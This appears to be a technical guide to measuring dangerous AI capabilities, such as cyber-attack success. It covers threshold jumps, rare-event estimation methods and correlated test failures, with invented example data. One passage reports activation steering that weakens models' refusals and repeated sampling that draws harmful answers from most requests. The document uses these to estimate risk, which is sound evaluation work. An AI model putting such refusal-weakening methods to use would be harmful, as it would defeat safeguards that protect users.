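The share passes 10% between 10 and 20 turns and 90% between 40 and 80, so the transition spans a 2- to 8-fold increase in turns. This is far narrower than on the mixed suites because the researchers built tasks of similar length. The figures show which tasks are possible at each limit, but not how often the model succeeds. Each limit got at most two runs per model, and two failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The full suite's curve would also stay below 50%, because the model never solved the other 51 tasks. Still, an evaluator who fills a suite with tasks of about the same length should expect a steeper curve than the published ones, and a test that stopped at 10 turns would have shown little sign of the steep rise.

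## Checking whether an apparent jump is real

When success appears suddenly at a larger budget, an evaluator should first rule out four other explanations: luck, the estimator used to produce the curve, a change in some other limit of the test, and all-or-nothing scoring. Checking them in this order saves money, because the first two need only the existing records, the third may need some repeat runs, and the fourth needs a second way of scoring. If none of them explains the jump, it is worth paying for new runs to test it directly.

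In this invented example, an evaluator gives a model five cyber tasks and makes 20 fresh runs on each task at each of four token caps, 400 runs in all. The table shows how many of the 20 runs succeeded at each task and cap.

| Task (invented data) | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
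| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 6% | 10% | 43% | 49% |

The overall success rate rises by 33 points between 4 and 8 million tokens, which looks like a threshold.

### Luck

Even at a constant success rate, a larger test budget makes at least one success more likely. If a model solves an item in 0.3% of attempts, the chance of at least one success is 26% in 100 attempts, 59% in 300 and 95% in 1,000. Testers can therefore report a capability as absent at a small budget and present at a larger one when the model hasn't changed.

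Toxicologists used to summarise a study by the highest dose that showed no harmful effect. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* says that this figure depends on the doses tested and the study's statistical power, and that studies with less power tend to give higher values. The smallest budget at which a model succeeded has the same flaw, since it falls as the evaluator makes more runs. The authority prefers to fit a curve to all the doses and read off the dose that produces a chosen effect. The equivalent for test budgets is to report the budgets that give 10% and 90% success, where the data allow it.

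A quick calculation shows whether luck could explain an apparent jump. If the smaller budget gave no successes and the larger gave c, the calculation is how often all c would fall in the larger batch if the success rate had not changed. With equal batches, this probability is about (1/2)^c, so it takes five successes to get below 5%. With 100 runs at the smaller budget and 300 at the larger, it is about 0.75^c, so two successes are weak evidence of a jump because both would fall in the larger batch 56% of the time.

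Task A has two successes, both in the 40 longer runs. That would happen 25% of the time with a constant success rate, so there is no reason to think longer runs helped. Task C went from 1 success to 17, a split that would occur by chance about once in five million tries.

### The estimator

A pass@k curve can't show a threshold, although some evaluators look for one there. Kazdan and colleagues prove that if an item has at least one success and one failure, its estimated pass@k for any single k determines the estimates for every other k. The curve therefore contains no more information than the count of successes, and it is smooth by construction.

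If the evaluator pools all 80 runs on task C, 36 of which succeeded, the estimated pass@k is 45% for one attempt, 70% for two and 91% for four. This curve does not show the jump, because it would be the same if each token cap had produced nine successes and there were no jump.

The estimates also differ greatly in precision. With 200 attempts at a success rate of 0.5%, the standard deviation of the pass@1 estimate is 0.5 percentage points. For pass@200 it is 48 percentage points, because that estimate can only be 0% or 100%. Kazdan and colleagues give both problems as reasons not to fit an ordinary regression line through pass@k estimates. Such a fit would treat estimates calculated from a single count of successes as independent measurements.

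To look for a threshold, the evaluator needs separate runs at each budget and a record of how many tokens each run had used when it succeeded. Separate runs make the points independent, whereas in a cumulative success curve from a single batch, one early success raises the curve at every later budget.

The recorded times are a useful cross-check. If the 8-million-token runs on task C mostly succeeded after 5 million tokens, the 4-million-token runs failed because they ended too early. If the longer runs mostly succeeded within 3 million tokens, the shorter runs had enough time to succeed too, so something else must have held them back. Perhaps the model was given its token limit and worked differently under a tight one. If the test varies the number of attempts instead, the equivalent record is the order of successes and failures.

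### Other limits in the test

A run can usually end for reasons other than the token cap, such as a turn cap, a timeout, a full context window, or a rule that stops a model that seems stuck. If one of these ends most runs first, raising the token cap has little effect and the curve flattens. McFadyen and colleagues warn that such a plateau may not be a real limit on what more compute can do. Removing the limit that was ending runs can then make the success rate jump, and it is easy to credit the jump to a larger token budget by mistake.

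Task D is an example. The logs show that every run on it at the two smaller caps ended at a 100-turn limit with tokens to spare, and that the evaluator had lifted this limit for the longer runs. On the other tasks, runs used up their tokens before reaching 100 turns. The evaluator repeats task D's short runs without the turn limit and gets 10 successes at 2 million tokens and 11 at 4 million. Success on task D therefore rises gradually, from 10 to 13 out of 20. The overall figures become 16%, 21%, 43% and 49%.

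Evaluators should therefore log why each run stopped. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, their rule against repeated answers ended 92.1% of the runs, so a flat curve there mostly reflects runs that stopped early. The model may well have been unable to produce new answers, but a different stopping rule or prompt might have led to better results. The researchers also repeated every run in which a single call to the model hit their 90-minute timeout, which kept the timeout from affecting the results.

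Context limits are harder to separate from token budgets because very long runs must compact their history. An evaluator who adds compaction and raises the token cap together can't tell which change helped. AISI acknowledges that it could not precisely separate the contributions of the model and the surrounding software in its long cyber runs. An evaluator can fix this by repeating the small-budget runs with the new software, so that only the budget differs.

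### All-or-nothing scoring

On a task with many steps, steady improvement on each step can produce what looks like a sudden rise in the completion rate. Over 20 steps, raising the reliability of each from 80% to 95% increases the completion rate from about 1% to 36%.

The check is to score partial progress as well as completed attacks. Suppose task C has 11 stages, and the typical run has finished 4 of them by 2 million tokens and 8 by 4 million. The model finishes two stages per million tokens, so it should complete the task at about 5.5 million. Its progress is steady, so the apparent jump comes from counting only completed attacks.

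The jump still matters. An attacker who completes 8 of 11 stages may have nothing usable, so the completion rate is still the right measure of danger. But partial scores give warning of the jump, which pass/fail results don't, as long as they measure real progress toward completing the task. An agent can complete eight easy stages and be no closer to passing the ninth.

### The emergence debate

Researchers argued for years about a similar question involving model size rather than test budgets. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In three-digit addition, a well-known example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and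 colleagues noted that exact-match scoring might hide gradual gains, but thought this was at best part of the explanation, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring methods explained most of the apparent jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability q, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability roughly q^L, which can rise sharply while q rises slowly. They found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also generated more test data and found that even the small models scored above zero on exact match.

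In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the all-or-nothing score but sampled each question until the model got it right, up to 100,000 times. They found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 that rose steadily with model size, where models would have scored zero on an ordinary test. From models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that one with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987% of a set of coding problems per attempt, and it solved 5.990%. Such a close match was probably luck, since the same method's prediction was 19% too high on another task. On five of eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns, success also grew faster with size than their scaling law allowed. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 times, so even this test had a detection limit.

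In a later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that the partial-credit metric is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also cite experiments in which jumps persist under continuous metrics.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits both sides fairly well. They took a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last layers 80 times, and retrained each copy on the same data. When a tenth of the data was multiple-choice questions, some copies scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing, because only some had learned the answer format. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure. In a larger model, all the copies learned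 the format. In their experiments on addition, the share of training runs that learned the skill mostly rose gradually with size, so someone who trains only one model per size may see a jump even where the probability of learning the skill rises gradually. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds similar sudden, random gains in small models during training, when they learn the attention patterns a task needs.

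None of this is evidence about what happens when one finished model gets more tokens or attempts, but the lessons about measurement still apply. A measured success rate of zero may hide a small true rate, the scoring method can create an apparent jump, and a single run at each point can mislead.

### Testing the jump directly

After the first four checks, the invented suite still rises from 21% to 43% between 4 and 8 million tokens, mostly because of task C. The next check compares this rise with the gain from fresh attempts, since an attacker could make two runs of 4 million tokens instead of one run of 8 million. Doubling the number of fresh attempts can never add more than 25 points, and from 21% it can raise success to at most 1 − 0.79², or 38%. The suite's 43% is slightly higher, but with 100 runs at each cap the difference could be chance.

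The result is clearer when the tasks are plotted separately. Success on task C rose from 5% to 85%, whereas two fresh short runs would have raised it to just under 10%. Even at the ends of the exact 95% intervals that most favour restarts, 25% for the short runs and 62% for the long ones, two short runs would reach only 44%. A longer run on task C therefore achieves something that restarts can't. Success on task B rose from 45% to 65%, which restarts could explain, since two short runs would reach 70%.

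The evaluator picked out task C because it had the largest rise, and the largest of many noisy differences is usually partly luck. Someone who compares neighbouring budgets on 50 items at four budgets makes 150 comparisons, and a 5% false alarm rate could produce seven or eight jumps from nothing. The apparent jump therefore needs fresh runs, which the evaluator should keep separate from the first batch. Some of them should go to new budgets inside the gap. For task C, 20 more runs at each of four caps give:

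| Cap in tokens (invented data) | Successes in 20 fresh runs |
|---|---|
| 4 million | 0 |
| 5 million | 3 |
| 6 million | 17 |
| 8 million | 18 |

The jump is still there and is narrower than it first appeared. Success rises from 15% to 85% as the budget grows by a factor of 1.2, whereas independent fresh attempts would need a factor of about 12. The transition window is harder to determine because success seems to level off at about 90%, and the data don't show exactly what budget it takes to reach that level.

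The fresh runs can also decide between a smooth curve and one with a break. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, give a general formula for curves that change slope. With one break it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here x is the budget or other quantity being increased, y is the performance measure, d is the position of the break, and f sets how sharp the break is, with smaller values making it sharper. The other constants set the levels and slopes. Caballero and colleagues note that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit proves little. They tested the formula on larger scales left out of the fitting, where it beat four simpler formulas on 69% of image classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. Even with one break, it has six unknowns, too many to fit with results from only four or six budgets.

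Two simpler models are enough for task C. The smooth one is an ordinary S-curve (a logistic curve in the logarithm of the budget), with two unknowns. The other has one success rate below a break and another above it. Fitted to the first batch of runs, they make these predictions for the fresh ones:

| Cap in tokens | S-curve | Break | Fresh runs (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 11% | 2.5% | 0% |
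| 5 million | 25% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 6 million | 41% | 87.5% | 85% |
| 8 million | 70% | 87.5% | 90% |

A model's score is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each fresh success and failure. The model with a break scores about 18,000 times higher than the gradual one. This assumes a break halfway between 4 and 8 million tokens on a logarithmic scale, because the first batch doesn't show where in that gap the break falls. Averaged over every position in the gap, the factor is about 4,700. The evaluator has to make these choices before looking at the fresh runs, or the break will end up wherever it fits them best. This comparison rules out a gradual rise, but it can't distinguish a true break from a very steep curve.

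The last step is to check how much the suite's overall rise depends on the choice of tasks. If the evaluator treats the 200 runs at 4 and 8 million tokens as independent, the 95% interval for the 22-point rise is about 9 to 35 points. But repeated runs on one task don't show how results vary between tasks. A better method is to draw five tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats, keep all the runs of each drawn task together, and recalculate the rise many times. Task C is missing from a third of these draws, and the rise then averages only 7.5 points. Task C appears at least twice in about a quarter of the draws, and the rise is then at least 32 points. The jump on task C is well established, but the suite provides very little evidence about how common such tasks are.

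To put uncertainty bands on its estimates of cyber ability, AISI resamples 1,000 times, drawing both tasks and runs. This method assumes that the tasks are independent, so the bands are too narrow if several tasks share an obstacle.

### What it means to find no jump

A test that finds no jump rules out only the jumps it could have detected. Suppose every run at one budget fails. The table shows how many of an equal number of runs at the next budget must succeed for the difference to have less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. It also shows how high the true success rate must be for the test to have a 95% chance of finding at least that many successes.

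| Runs at each budget | Successes needed | Smallest jump from zero that the test reliably detects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | to 92% |
| 20 | 5 | to 40% |
| 100 | 5 | to 9% |
| 300 | 5 | to 3% |

With the usual five runs, an evaluator can miss an item whose success rate jumps from 0% to 50%. The 20 runs per cap in the invented data would probably catch that, but they can't rule out a jump from 0% to 5% on task A, which might be the jump that matters if the capability is dangerous enough.

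If the test budgets are a factor of ten apart, fresh attempts alone can add nearly 70 percentage points, so even a large rise may not be sharp. Doubling the budget each time gives a much stricter test. Evaluators should also report a threshold as a range, such as "between 5 and 6 million tokens". *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data*, also from the European Food Safety Authority, cites a similar convention that places a threshold dose between the highest dose without an observed effect and the lowest dose with one.

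More data of the same kind may not show whether a jump is real. *Molecular Signaling Network Motifs Provide a Mechanistic Basis for Cellular Threshold Responses* argues that dose-response data alone can rarely identify a threshold with certainty, and looks for mechanisms that would produce one. An evaluator can look for a mechanism by reading the transcripts. If successful runs on task C all needed about 5.5 million tokens to work through the same 11 stages, that explains the jump and makes it more believable. If an item has failed at every budget, the transcripts may show whether its runs were still making progress when they ended.

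No number of runs can rule out a jump above the largest budget tested, such as the one at 30 million tokens or more on The Last Ones.

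## Estimating success rates too small to observe

An evaluator who sees no successes can use the rule of three to set an upper bound on the success rate, but lowering that bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 attempts at a single item. Several methods estimate such rates with far fewer attempts, either by breaking the task into parts that are more likely to succeed or by making success more likely and then correcting for it. All of these methods rely on assumptions that the test results alone can't confirm.

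### Multiplying the success rates of stages

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The evaluator divides the task into stages that the model must complete in order, and starts each later stage from a prepared state in which the earlier stages are complete. The evaluator then measures the success rate at each stage and multiplies the rates to estimate the success rate on the whole task.

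Suppose a cyber task has four stages with success rates of 20%, 10%, 25% and 20%, which multiply to 0.1%. With n runs at each stage, the squared relative error of the product is roughly the sum of (1 − pᵢ)/(n·pᵢ) over the stages, where pᵢ is the success rate at stage i. With 100 runs per stage, that is (4 + 9 + 3 + 4)/100 = 0.2, so the standard error is about 45% of the estimate. Direct sampling needs about 5,000 full runs for the same precision, and 100 full runs would have a 90% chance of producing no successes.

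How much compute the milestone method saves depends on when failed runs stop. If a full run stops at the first stage it fails, it attempts 1.2 stages on average, so 5,000 full runs make about 6,100 stage attempts, compared with 400 for the milestone method. The saving is larger if failed runs continue to the token cap.

The multiplication is valid only if each prepared state represents the states that the model would reach by itself. Suppose that half of the runs that pass the first stage find an administrator's password and half find an ordinary user's. The second stage succeeds 20% of the time with the administrator's password and never with the ordinary user's, so its average success rate is the 10% above. An evaluator who writes the starting state by hand will measure 20% and double the final estimate if it includes the administrator's password, or measure zero if it includes the ordinary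 user's.

Much larger errors are possible if one hidden factor decides every stage. Suppose the model finds a good plan in 1% of runs and then passes all four stages, but fails every stage in the other runs. If the prepared states don't contain the plan, each stage has a measured success rate of 1%, and the product is one in 100 million, even though the true rate is 1%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-stage version of this counterexample.

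The same assumption lets the method produce very low upper bounds from few runs. In one of the DeepMind tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at each of four stages, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed full runs would give a bound of about 9% at the same 97.5% level. The reported bound is much lower because the method treats the stages as separate hurdles, an assumption for which the forty failures provide no evidence.

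A low success rate per run can also understate the risk from an attacker who keeps partial progress. In the four-stage example, an attacker who starts again after every failure needs 1,000 full runs on average, while one who can retry each stage separately needs only 5 + 10 + 4 + 5 = 24 stage attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this distinction to the Gemini result. If their assumptions hold, the forty failures imply that an attacker's total chance of success stays below 1% for at least 169 stage attempts if they restart after each failure, but guarantee this for only 10 if they keep their progress.

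### How the milestone method performed

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared milestone estimates with success rates from full runs. They chose ten highly sequential tasks with two to eight stages each, such as debugging a script and using its output in a calculation. The tests used GPT-4o for most tasks and GPT-3.5 for the easier ones. They ran each full task 100 times and each stage 100 times, starting each later stage from one of the model's own successful runs at the stage before.

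They scored the full runs in two ways. The strict score required the right answer at every stage, in order, while the outcome score looked only at the final answer. These are five of the ten tasks:

| Task | Strict score | Milestone estimate | Outcome score | Expert-guided estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing and running a script | 1% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging a script | 30% | 36% | 40% | 5% |
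| Following a trail of puzzle files | 46% | 39% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Calculating volumes of freon | 58% | 56% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates were close to the strict scores, and only one task's strict score fell outside its estimate's interval. But they underestimated the outcome scores, and seven of the ten outcome scores fell above their intervals. Two of those seven were above by less than two percentage points, which could easily be noise in the full runs, but the puzzle trail and the freon task were above by more than 25 points.

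The estimates were too low because models also succeeded without following the evaluator's list of milestones. They skipped stages, did them in another order, or reached the right final answer after a wrong intermediate one. The milestone method doesn't count these successes, so it will usually underestimate the overall success rate, especially on open-ended tasks.

A further problem is that the estimate can depend on which solutions the second stage starts from. Only one of the ten tasks, script editing, had a success rate low enough to resemble a dangerous-capability test. Just seven of 100 runs passed its first stage, all with poor-quality solutions, and every second-stage run had to continue from one of those seven. The resulting estimate was 0.1%, but it rose to 4.3% when the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead. The strict score of 1% rests on one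 success in 100 runs, which is too little evidence to tell which estimate is closer. The outcome score of three successes is harder to reconcile with the lower estimate. Even at 0.3%, the top of that estimate's interval, three or more successes would occur less than 1% of the time.

### Asking an expert to choose

Multiplying stage success rates doesn't give a usable estimate if the model fails a stage every time. In that case, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each. An expert then selects the first one that would make progress, and the run continues from there.

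To correct for the expert's help, the method adds a penalty of log₂(i(i + 1)) bits each time the expert chooses the action ranked i. This is equivalent to multiplying the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). If the expert picks the action ranked first, then the one ranked third, then the one ranked second, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.7%.

The correction does not depend on how often the model would have made progress by itself. Each step halves the estimate even if every candidate is fine and the expert always takes the first, so ten trivial steps reduce it to about 0.1%. For example, the model solved the doubling task in the table 96% of the time, but the expert-guided estimate was 0.4%, which is the value you get when the expert takes the first candidate eight times.

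Højmark and colleagues used 16 candidates per step and three guided runs per task. They found that both methods reduce variance compared with direct sampling, but expert best-of-N underestimates the true rates much more severely, and its estimates correlate little with them. They left failed guided runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates, but the estimates were still too low on every task.

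A more sensible weight is the share of candidates that would make progress. If the expert approves 3 of 10, the step contributes a factor of 0.3. In an early trial by the same researchers, this weighting gave 37% on the puzzle trail, much closer to the strict score of 46%, but only 24% on the freon task. The method assumes that the model never recovers from an action the expert rejects, which becomes less plausible as models get better at correcting their mistakes. Expert guidance is therefore more useful for finding where a model gets stuck, and whether it could finish with a small hint, than for estimating a probability.

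### Reading and reweighting output probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a particular output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a five-token output has a 10% probability, the whole output has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the evaluator can calculate this without sampling any outputs.

This gives the exact probability of one wording, but a dangerous answer may have millions of wordings. The probability of any one of them is only a lower bound on the chance of a dangerous answer, and for long solutions the bound is useless. If a model assigns a 90% probability to each token of a human-written, 1,000-token exploit, it has about a 1 in 10^46 chance of reproducing that text, but it might still write a working exploit quite often.

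Importance sampling covers many wordings at once. The evaluator samples from a modified model that produces the target behaviour more often, then weights each success by

w = (probability under the original model) / (probability under the modified model)

The estimate is the sum of the successes' weights divided by the number of samples. For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer in 0.01% of samples and the modified model does so in 10%. If the modification makes every harmful answer 1,000 times likelier, each has a weight of 0.001. In 500 samples from the modified model, the evaluator should see about 50 harmful answers, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate. If the evaluator instead drew 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

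The estimate is correct on average provided the modified model can produce every output the original can, but a single batch can still be misleading. Suppose the harmful answers come in two equally likely forms, and the modification makes one more common and the other even rarer. Nearly every batch will then contain only the first form and give half the true rate. Very occasionally, a batch will include the second form with an enormous weight. In the other batches, the successes can all have similar weights, so nothing in the batch shows that half the probability is missing.

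In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) added a vector to models' internal activations to make them less likely to refuse. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of brute-force sampling. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

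Their brute-force results also show that testing one answer per request can miss harmful responses that appear with repeated sampling. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when each was randomly sampled 10,000 times. Errors by the automated judge probably explain only part of that increase, since the same judge flagged just 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo 3 7B.

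For rarer events, Yang, Mittal and colleagues trained the modified model by changing its weights (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). The training doesn't require examples of the event, only a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even with training included. Its estimates on GPT-2 were still rough. The 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

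### Searching for inputs that trigger an output

The randomness can also come from the input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python tokens. For each combination, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model calls, so direct sampling would almost always have found nothing.

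They compared four methods:

- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling makes input tokens more common if they raise the target's score, treating each position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favour the target, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each of n recorded internal activations into two parts and recombines them in all n² ways, as if the parts were independent.
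- Gaussian Logit Difference fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and reads off the tail.

The two importance sampling methods did best, the first on smaller models and the second on larger ones. The decomposition came third, and the bell curve barely beat guessing a constant. However, many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's outputs with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. An evaluator who doesn't know the true probabilities can't fit such a formula.

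*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reran the comparison with a score that accepts estimates of zero. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods no longer performed best, because they often failed to find any triggering input for the rarest tokens. The decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when the score penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety evaluator might want.

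A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that an output is impossible. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the hashes as random.

### Why long agent runs are harder

Importance weights multiply across tokens, so small differences between the original and modified models build up. Suppose the ratio between their probabilities typically varies by 5% at each token, independently of the other tokens. After 100 tokens, 500 weighted samples are worth about 390 equally weighted ones. After 10,000 tokens, the weights differ so much that a handful of samples determines the estimate. Agents in cyber tests can use millions of tokens. Only the tokens the model writes affect the weights, because the practice machine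 responds in the same way to either model and its replies cancel out of the ratio.

Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by switching back to the original model partway through the answer, so that later tokens don't affect the weight. This should work well if the opening words determine whether a model refuses, but it will help less if a cyber attack depends on many decisions spread over a long run. These methods also need token probabilities, and the two that modify the model need access to its internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack.

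*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explores outputs through a chain of small changes, without training a modified model. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events and found none of those with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Small changes may never lead from ordinary outputs to an isolated group of dangerous ones.

### Splitting a run at intermediate states

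Splitting is an older technique from physics and engineering that looks better suited to agents, because it needs no token probabilities. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the procedure for simulated networks. For an agent it would go as follows:

1. Choose a score for progress through the task and a series of levels on it.
2. Start a batch of runs and save the complete state of each one that reaches the next level.
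3. Drop the runs that fall short, and start a new batch of the same size from the saved states, with fresh randomness.
4. Repeat up to the final level, then multiply the shares of runs that got through.

If 10% of the runs that reach each of six levels pass it, the overall success rate is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, the evaluator makes 6,000 partial runs and gets a relative standard error of about 23% under ideal conditions. Direct sampling would take a million runs on average to produce one success. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) also describes an adaptive version, which sets the levels during the test by keeping the most advanced runs, up to a fixed fraction of the total.

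Splitting resembles the milestone method but doesn't need a fixed list of subtasks. In the password example, the saved states would contain both kinds of password in roughly the right proportions, and a run that found a shortcut would pass several levels at once. Its main statistical weakness is that later runs share ancestors. If only seven runs reach the first level, a thousand runs continued from them still cover only what can follow from those seven starting points.

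The evaluator must be able to restart a run exactly where it stopped. For a cyber task, that means saving the practice machine along with the model's context. This is feasible on virtual machines, unless the agent has used outside services that can't be rewound.

Finding a good progress score is hard. Yang and colleagues point out that many agent failures, such as deleting important data, are all-or-nothing. The ideal score would be the probability of eventual success from the current state, but at the start of a run that is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. Training a second model to predict it requires examples of success, which are scarce. With a poor score, the evaluator drops runs that were on an unusual route to success.

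In their single-token setting, Parulekar and Liu could use how far the target token trailed the leading one as a natural score. Their splitting method worked on internal activations rather than text and had less bias than the decomposition, though its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, it ranked first on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. These results are encouraging, but the setting is very different from an agent attacking a network, and none of the language-model papers here tests splitting on long agent runs.

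### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Enough money for several times 1/p runs | Direct sampling | Cost |
| Only one plausible order of stages | Milestones | Missed routes make the estimate too low |
| Restartable runs and a good measure of progress | Splitting | A few early runs determine the result |
| Short outputs and access to the model's internals | Importance sampling | Missed forms of success make the estimate too low |
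| The model always fails at the same stage | Expert guidance | The resulting number is not a probability |

Few tasks fit the second row well. Phuong and colleagues' Bitcoin wallet task does, because the model has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, and it is hard to think of another way to set one up. For most cyber tasks, evaluators should treat a milestone estimate as a rough lower figure and shouldn't use the top of its interval as a safety limit.

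Before relying on one of these methods, an evaluator can test it on an easier item where direct sampling also works. If the true rate is 5%, 500 full runs should produce about 25 successes, enough to show whether the indirect estimate is off by a factor of two or more. A method that passes this test may still be inaccurate at a rate of 0.01%, but a large disagreement is a good reason to drop it.

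Some direct runs on the hard item are also worth making, because a single success can overturn a very low estimate. If the milestone method estimates a success rate of 1 in 100,000, there is only a 0.3% chance of seeing a success in 300 full runs. If the model does succeed once in those runs, the evaluator should read the transcript of the successful run, which will probably show a route that the stages left out.

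## Allowing for failures that test items share

A model that fails all 50 items in a test may have failed each for a different reason or all for the same one. If the practice machines lack a tool that every item needs, the model will fail them all, and the evaluator will learn very little about its ability. The rule of three would still put its success rate below about 6%. When a shared cause of failure is removed, success can also rise across the whole suite at once.

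### Three patterns called correlation

Evaluators use the word correlation for differences in difficulty, for dependence between attempts, and for causes of failure that several items share.

Differences in difficulty between items make attempts at the same item more likely to have the same outcome. If a model always solves half of the items and never solves the other half, you can predict the next attempt at an item from a previous one. This happens even if attempts at each item are independent and have the same chance of success.

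Attempts depend on each other if the result of one helps predict the result of another even when the item's success rate is already known. For example, if a practice machine hangs all morning, every attempt on it that morning fails.

Different items can fail for the same reason. The model may lack a skill that ten of them need, or refuse anything that mentions malware. The scaffold (the software that runs the model as an agent) may cut off long commands. Some items may also be nearly identical.

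The intraclass correlation, r, can measure any of these. It ranges from 0 to 1 and describes how strongly two results from the same group tend to agree. A group may be the attempts at one item, or a family of items that rely on the same skill, tool or template. A reported r is hard to use unless the evaluator states what the groups were.

### The effective sample size

Suppose a group has n results, each a success with probability p, and any two of them have correlation r. Each result has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r·p(1 − p). With n results and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, the number of successes has variance

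n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)r]

For independent results the variance would be just n·p(1 − p). Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent results that would estimate the average equally well:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, 10 results count as 5.3 independent results, 100 count as 9.2 and 1,000 count as 9.9. The formula approaches 1/r as n grows, so results from this group can never count as more than 10.

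Bay and Yearick calculated r from logs released by Brown and colleagues, which contain 10,000 attempts at each maths problem. Here each group consists of the attempts at one problem, so r reflects differences in difficulty between problems.

| Model and problems | Average success | r | Most that one problem's attempts can count for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, grade-school maths | 77% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
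| Llama 3 70B, grade-school maths | 93% | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 27% | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 48% | 0.61 | 1.6 |

Ten thousand attempts at one problem therefore estimate the benchmark average only about as well as single attempts at two different problems. They measure that problem's success rate almost exactly but provide little information about other problems. A million attempts spread evenly over 100 problems would estimate the average about as well as single attempts at 210 different problems.

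This limit applies only if the items represent a larger set of possible tasks. An evaluator who wants only the average over these 50 items can keep improving the estimate by adding attempts.

The limit is also much looser when successes are rare. In the beta-binomial model, r equals 1/(α + β + 1), so the earlier example with α = 0.5, β = 49.5 and an average success rate of 1% has r = 1/51. Up to 51 attempts per item can add information about the average. Stopping after two attempts, though reasonable for the maths benchmarks, would be a poor rule for a suite like that.

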